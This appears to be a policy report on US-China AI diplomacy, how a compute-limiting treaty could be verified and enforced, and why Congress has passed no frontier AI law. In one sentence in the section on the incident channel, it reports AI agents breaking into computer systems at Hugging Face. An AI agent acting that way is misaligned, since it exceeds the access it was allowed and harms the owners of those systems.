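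The last of the three questions matters most for a slowdown because it assumes that developers should sometimes stop training. A think tank with these connections would probably not publish an idea that the ministry strongly opposed. But Liu does not speak for the government, and agreeing to define a threshold is much easier than agreeing to stop training when a company reaches it.

Li Yan, who directs another of the institute's research centers, recommends a similar start in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*. The two governments would notify each other of major accidents and rehearse their response to extreme scenarios. Li is more optimistic than Liu about red lines and suggests that international rules could eventually cap the intensity of competition. In return, Li expects the United States to stop trying to cut off China's supply chain.

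### Why the country behind resists a freeze

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. This objection would be reasonable even if everyone calling for a slowdown were sincere, because a freeze is worth less to the country that is behind.

A small extension of the earlier payoff illustration shows how much less. Suppose again that a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0.2 and a catastrophe nothing, and that a two-way race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. A country that is behind might win a safe race 30 percent of the time. For that country, racing is worth

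(1 − *p*)(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44(1 − *p*).

If being frozen in second place is worth 0.4, the country that is behind would prefer to race unless it thought *p* was above about 9 percent. Two equal countries would each win half the time, so racing would be worth 0.6(1 − *p*) to each. Joint restraint at parity is worth 0.8, as before, so both would prefer it at any level of risk. The numbers are invented and the comparison ignores cheating, but it shows how a government could refuse a freeze while it was behind and accept the same freeze after catching up, without changing its mind about the danger.

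China's domestic policy has followed a similar pattern. Singer and Sheehan found that the balance between control and growth has shifted with Beijing's view of its strength relative to others. For example, Beijing loosened controls after ChatGPT's release, when it saw that it had fallen behind. If foreign policy works the same way, China may become more willing to accept limits as it catches up, but it may lose interest again if it expects to pull ahead.

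The form of the limit also affects whether China would accept it. If China and the United States slowed down in the same proportion, the United States would keep the same lead in ability. If they agreed on a ceiling, China would reach it some months after the United States and the lead would disappear. A ceiling should therefore be easier for Beijing to accept. But it would be harder for Washington, and it would conflict with Amodei's aim of keeping the democracies as far ahead as possible.

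Export controls make it harder to persuade China to accept limits, even though they make it easier for the United States to slow down alone. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was restricting China's access to computing power at the same time. Amodei sees the controls as protecting the lead that gives America time to slow down, but in Beijing they look like proof that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

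### What the two governments have agreed

After Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in 2023, their governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. The table below follows, up to September 2026, a chronology in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) by the state broadcaster CCTV. The last row relies on Trump's remarks and a Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

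| Meeting | What came out of it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed the risks of AI and its global governance | Any commitment |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other weapons, and any way of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments would start a new dialogue on AI | What the dialogue should achieve |
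| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Limits on building or releasing AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions, and there should be "joint guardrails" | Definitions, and any way of checking |

None of these understandings is binding.

Unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019, helped prepare the Geneva meeting, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Geneva produced no substantive joint statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that one came six months later, with the nuclear agreement.

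Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which China had never said before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The agreement covers only that decision, so it still lets both countries use AI to detect an attack or advise the people who decide. Xi criticised Biden's export controls on chips at the same meeting. China was therefore willing to accept a limit on AI during a dispute over chips, though this limit did not hold it back in the race for better models.

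The official talks then lapsed for two years, which is why Xiao Qian (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua, considers the decision in Beijing to restart them significant. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by CISS, the Tsinghua center where she is deputy director, mentions constructive exchanges between the two presidents and an agreement to launch a dialogue, but no limits on AI. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials thought talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

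*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, went further and proposed that the dialogue take up the pace of AI development itself. The published results of the Washington summit don't mention that idea.

The incident channel was the main result in Washington. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood it was already working. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, compared the idea to the "red phone", the link Moscow and Washington set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That link let the two governments talk quickly in an emergency but did not limit their weapons.

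Neither government has published a list of the incidents it will report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. An American disclosure rule would therefore help the channel work.

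### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua, the official news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained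 how anyone would monitor compliance.

It's also unclear what counts as human involvement. A commander might approve each strike, or approve a whole operation and leave the rest to a machine. CCTV relays a CNN story about an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the report at the last moment and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The patrol nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake even though humans were involved throughout.

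Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference without saying what they were. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He also said that "whoever wins SI [his name for AI] wins". In Shenzhen, he had promised to oppose "globalist regulation". These statements are compatible only if the guardrails are narrow or he wants each country to write its own.

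The Commerce Department tightened its limits on rented computing power three days before the summit, but China went ahead with it. As in 2024, the chip controls did not stop the two leaders from agreeing on how armies should use AI. They might still prevent an agreement on AI development, where computing power is the main issue.

Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. For that meeting, the Reuters report *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions only tariff cuts and the trade truce, which it says will expire on 10 January. It mentions no result from the round of AI talks due in November.

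### Could talks lead to limits?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be near the most the United States and China will accept. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. The content of the agreements supports his view. They cover how armies use AI and what governments tell each other after an accident. None restricts the training or release of a model or slows either country's progress, so even a government determined never to slow down could have signed them all.

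China has kept agreeing to talk, with both Biden and Trump, even though its complaints about export controls went unanswered, so it is wrong to claim that no agreement is possible. There is no public sign that Washington has asked China to slow down, so the claim that it never will is still untested. Trump called the effort to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" ten days before he received Xi in Washington. Because he had publicly ruled out an American slowdown, Chinese officials had little reason to say what they would accept in exchange for one.

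A shared testing rule would require the least change from China. China already tests public models before release, mostly for forbidden content, and it could add tests for whether they help with biological weapons or cyberattacks without slowing its developers much. A coordinated slowdown is less likely. Chan asks why China would agree to one when it sees no imminent crisis and its companies are trying to move faster. A serious accident, persuasive evidence of danger or a much smaller American lead could change China's position. A permanent ban on superintelligence has the least support, since Zeng's interview is not a statement of government policy.

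Any limit on development would also have to overcome suspicion on both sides. Ma predicted that American companies would keep going while others slowed down, and American opponents of a slowdown say almost exactly the same about China. Neither government is likely to accept the other's word, so an agreement would need a way for each to check that the other is complying.

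## Could an agreement with China be checked and enforced?

Suppose the United States and China agree to slow AI development, but China secretly carries on. The more closely the United States complies, the more China gains by cheating. Opponents conclude that an agreement nobody can check is worse than none, because it holds back only the side that complies. This objection applies only to a coordinated slowdown or a moratorium by treaty.

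People who design such agreements accept most of this, including Baker, Kulp and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) replies that better inspection can build trust. Late in the Cold War, new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

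### Why count chips?

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for smaller runs above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would ban another run of that size. It would also ban keeping computing power equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

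To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know who holds advanced chips, where the chips are and what they are running. Chips are easier to track than data and algorithms, which can be copied and sent anywhere, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Counting chips would still leave a gap, because most proposals exempt gaming processors, and the best of these are nearly as capable.

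Inspectors could combine several methods. The readiness column below draws on Baker and colleagues and on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each new chip | Older chips and secret resales | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Location check | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips in transit or storage | Needs engineering; Nvidia is building one |
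| Inspection | Whether declared chips are there | Undeclared sites | Usable now |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centers | Small sites, and what any site is running | Usable now for large sites |
| Network monitors | Whether traffic matches declared work | Undeclared chips | Designs exist, but need building and testing |
| Evidence from training runs | Whether a run happened as declared | Undeclared runs | Needs research |
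| Meters inside chips | How much calculation a chip has done | Chips made without them | Up to 4 years to develop and 4 more to spread |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any kind of violation | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, but with unknown reliability |

### Following declared chips

A registry would record each chip from the factory to the data center, starting with a large backlog of chips already made. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. That cluster could still be very large, since a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt of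 power.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a request that only that chip can answer, using a built-in secret key, and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Someone might cheat by using unusually fast cables to make a chip look closer than it is, or by taking control of one of the servers.

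The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips. In November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. These checks serve American export controls. Under a treaty, China would be unlikely to trust results from servers run by an American company, so the two governments would have to run the servers together.

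Inspectors can also visit and read serial numbers, but a 2026 indictment shows how someone might fool them. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved filling a data center with dummy servers with realistic labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work.

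They also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, a request for 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred were missing, inspectors would have to request about 300 for a 95 percent chance. The burden on owners would be small, because data centers already replace faulty chips regularly.

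### Finding hidden data centers

None of this helps if a government never declares a site. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency has since drawn on much wider information about each country.

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit inside a shipping container. Power records are also of limited use for finding small AI sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure of 10,000 comes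 from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a determined government might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much harm a hidden site could do depends on where the treaty sets its limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second. If it averages half that during training, an undeclared site would reach the limits in various proposals after these times:

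| Hidden H100s | 10^24 (MIRI) | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed MIRI's limit in three weeks. The same site would need decades to reach a limit of 10^27 operations, but that limit would allow models trained with 250 times as much computation as R1. A government that wants a strict limit therefore has to find much smaller sites than it would under a loose one.

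An agreement would have to rely heavily on people to expose secret AI projects. Such a project needs engineers, and any of them might talk to a foreign government or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple to start, but say their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Smaller sites need fewer people, so they would be harder to find this way.

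### Checking what chips are running

A treaty that let companies keep using existing models would also need a way to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise what their computers are doing.

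Harack and colleagues describe a method that could check the work without exposing company secrets:

1. A device on the data center's network records the traffic between chips and produces a short code from it. The code commits the owner to that exact record without revealing what it contains.
2. The owner later sends the full record to a neutral data center that both governments built and guard together.
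3. Computers there confirm that the record matches the code and test whether the work obeyed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for the recording device. Inspectors could also ask a developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training. They could then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of the training and see whether they get the same result. Researchers still have to work out how to detect code and data designed to fool these partial reruns.

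Meters inside the chips would give the most detail, but nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so neither Chinese nor American officials could rule out a hidden function in the other country's chips, such as Nvidia's or Huawei's. Network devices can use older, simpler technology that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install these devices after as little as several months of focused work, though nobody has yet shown what doing so on a large scale would take.

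They conclude that governments cannot verify detailed rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Scher and colleagues would place inspectors permanently beside the chips and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Confirming that a chip is off is easy. A treaty can therefore start early if governments are willing to lose a lot of useful computing, and inspectors could allow more of it back as verification technology improves. A complete stop is also easier to check than a slowdown in which everyone keeps training at a reduced pace.

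Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information, and few governments would readily accept either.

### The Megaspeed case

Export controls already test how well the United States can track chips, and the results so far are poor. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it was also smuggling chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

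The case became notorious in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List, so they need a license to buy American technology, and such licenses are usually refused. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that Alibaba, which owns one of the six, told Bloomberg it had never diverted restricted chips.

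Officials had suspected Megaspeed for nearly two years, if not longer, before they blacklisted it. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Before Megaspeed, it had added nobody to the blacklist since October 2025. Reuters reported, in the Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, that the administration had held off blacklisting more than 100 other flagged companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid angering Beijing.

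Better sensors would not have removed that reluctance, because the wish for good relations that makes a treaty possible can also make a government slow to accuse its partner of breaking it. A two-year delay would also be disastrous in a treaty between countries six to eight months apart in AI development. A location check would also have missed Alibaba's use of any chips it rented in Southeast Asia, because those chips were where their owner said they were.

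Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Institute for Progress projections Alexander used imply that smuggled chips make up about two-thirds of the computing power China adds. Those chips would be readily available for a hidden data center, since nobody has a reliable record of them.

China is also making more of its own hardware. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* links to a report that the Chinese memory maker CXMT is aiming for 30 percent of the world market for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, by 2030. An American registry can track Nvidia's chips but not Huawei's, so a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for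 some years.

### Limits that have to keep falling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 calculations to train today, a treaty bans training runs of that size or larger, and efficiency improves threefold every year. After one year, the model takes a third as many calculations, so the treaty no longer bans training it. To keep the ban effective, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

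| Years after signing | Calculations needed | Time on 10,000 hidden H100s | Time on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 6 years | 63 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2 years | 21 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8 months | 7 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3 months | 2 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 weeks | 9 months |

By the fourth year, a site that satellites can't recognise could train the model in nine months. Newer chips would shorten all these times, because a site of the same size could do more work. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a treaty to fail.

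MIRI's stricter limit of 10^24 would stay effective for longer. If the danger begins at 10^27 today, better algorithms would bring that threshold below the limit in a little over six years if they improve threefold a year, and in about ten if they improve twofold. But nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would slow the decline if it worked. But inspectors would then have to monitor research, which counting chips was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers can develop an idea almost anywhere, and inspectors would depend mostly on interviews and whistleblowers to find out.

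Falling requirements are a much bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a slowdown of a year or two. The limit has to fall by a factor of three over one year, which governments can plan for, but by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years.

### What happens to a country that cheats?

If one side broke the treaty, the simplest penalty would be for the other to stop complying too. This would require no organising, and it would deter cheating if inspectors detected violations quickly, well before the cheating side could erase the other's lead.

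Scher and colleagues also propose economic sanctions, visa bans and limits on chip supplies. The United States and its allies can threaten China with chip limits because they control most of the supply chain, though the threat will weaken as Chinese production grows. China could respond with controls on rare earths. Both countries could limit chip supplies to pressure smaller states, which matters because MIRI estimates that a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

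Engineers could also design chips that stop working unless their owners renew a digital license. Ansari expects many countries to reject this, because whoever issued the licenses could shut down a rival's AI industry. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk, but a government accused of breaking the agreement might then block it.

If all this fails, MIRI's treaty would allow members to disrupt a project to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a similar threat that does not require a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. As Hatz explains, each power's AI infrastructure would be vulnerable to attack, and fear of an attack would deter each power from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence.

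An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, while under MAIM a government would have to strike first, on its own judgment that a rival's research had become a bid for dominance. It might strike too early because of bad intelligence, or too late because the rival had hidden its work. The threat could start a war if both countries believed it. But Rendall and colleagues doubted that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, and a threat that neither believed would not deter them.

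Hatz also describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Credible threats of this kind would discourage the attacks that MAIM depends on. MAIM also needs much of the same information as a treaty, since a government cannot sabotage a data center it hasn't found.

### What arms control shows

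In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to check for them.

A later limit resembles a compute threshold more closely. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. American officials accused the Soviets for years of exceeding the limit, partly because the estimates were uncertain. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Two hostile governments can therefore accept a numerical limit, but they may need access to each other's most sensitive sites to settle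 disputes about it.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence for the objection. It came into force in 1975 with no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but violated it by running a huge secret weapons program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Whistleblowers may therefore take a long time to appear in a country that punishes them severely.

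The United States nevertheless lost little by complying. It had given up biological weapons on its own in 1969, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. An agreement that nobody can check is tolerable when the honest side gives up something it hardly needs. American leaders do not see frontier AI that way, so the objection holds for an unverified slowdown. It is much weaker against a verified slowdown that lasts a year or two and sets a limit high enough for inspectors to police.

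A country may also reject an agreement if it thinks the terms favor its rival. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing suspects that today's calls for an AI slowdown have the same aim.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Sensors can detect an atmospheric nuclear test from thousands of kilometers away, but a training run gives off only heat and ordinary network traffic. AI inspectors would also have to search commercial buildings full of customers' private data, which nuclear inspectors don't usually have to do. And while inspectors can confirm that an illegal warhead is gone by watching its owner dismantle it, a government that deletes an illegal model in front of them could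 still have a copy on a hard drive.

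## Why has Washington passed no binding law on advanced AI?

Any treaty with China would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress has not yet passed even a mild AI safety law. As of December 2026, no federal statute required frontier model developers to publish a safety plan, admit an auditor or report an accident. The bills that have advanced furthest would require disclosure and audits. A slowdown or moratorium would face the same obstacles with far fewer supporters in Congress.

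### The fight over state laws

Since 2025, much of the argument has been about whether states may regulate AI. That year Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. He put the ban into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority if its provisions concern money, so the ban took the form of a threat to withhold federal funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed deleting the ban (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*), and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

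The margin probably overstates how united the senators were, because a provision's supporters gain little by defending it once it is certain to fail. In September, Cruz said his idea was "not at all dead". An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Roll Call's *White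 House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that the order exempted laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republicans considered adding federal preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. The administration was wary even of voluntary testing. Trump cancelled the first order on it in May, and the order he signed in June cut the test period from 90 days to 30.

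On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about state AI laws. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which Butler heads, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC also has to base its theory on older consumer protection law, because Congress has written no federal scheme for AI.

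The administration has influenced state laws without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In Utah, a White House letter helped stop a Republican's bill on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Two members of the House tried to trade preemption for safety rules. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In it they offered the industry a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, in exchange for the compulsory audits every six months that they offered safety advocates.

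Unions, consumer groups and the House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states later signed a letter against the freeze. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The legal research group LawAI advised against passing the draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

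On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Under the bill, larger developers would have all the duties of smaller ones and more, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Developer | Who counts | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
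| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the plan is good enough |

The yearly audit checks only whether a company keeps its promises, so a company could pass by promising little beyond the legal minimum. The licensed verifier would judge whether the promises are adequate. But the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk at which a less useful model would fail.

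Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the model. A risk would count as catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

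In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Such duties are the core of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their power to regulate how people use AI and to protect minors.

### The case against an early federal law

Opponents of AI regulation often say that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure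 depends mostly on the group's assumptions about growth. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that a patchwork of laws favors "deep-pocketed large, Big Tech companies", as Lima-Strong (2026) records in *Transcript*.

This argument is serious when made on behalf of a small company that sells AI products in many states, but it is weak against frontier safety laws. Only a few states have such laws, and they are similar enough that the June draft appears to have borrowed from several, according to lawyers cited in Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The laws' heaviest duties also fall on companies that can easily afford lawyers.

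Another objection is that early rules soon become outdated. Opponents can point to Colorado, which replaced its 2024 law after two years. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by licensing verifiers and letting them improve their methods, instead of fixing a test in the statute. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Under the act, a new official in the Commerce Department would set the details by regulation.

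Like a treaty limit, the compute threshold could still become outdated, because more efficient training could let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute. The new official could raise the threshold, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it.

Some opponents also suspect that the largest companies are writing the rules for their own benefit. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, relays a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act. It warns that if only a handful of firms can do the assessments, the shortage of assessors could have the effect of a ban. But it acknowledges that small developers would be exempt from the strictest duties, since only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed verifier.

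The verifiers' independence may be a bigger problem. Each very large developer would hire its own, and a verifier that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are, and the government could revoke the license of one that did poor work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models instead. That would remove the financial conflict but would let an administration favor some companies over others.

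### Committees and the price of preemption

A bill normally needs a committee's approval before the whole House votes on it, and a broad bill may need approval from several. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as one bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They split it up, and eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," was still hoping for a hearing in November.

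A special committee on AI could shorten a bill's path through Congress, but it would take power from existing committee chairs. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out such a panel. In November, some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

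Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, divides the lawmakers whose votes a bill needs. Many Democrats will not give up strong state laws for a weaker federal one, and some Republicans defend state powers on principle. But the industry and the White House want a single national rulebook more than anything else from Congress, so they have little reason to accept a bill without one. As a result, neither side can pass a bill the other opposes.

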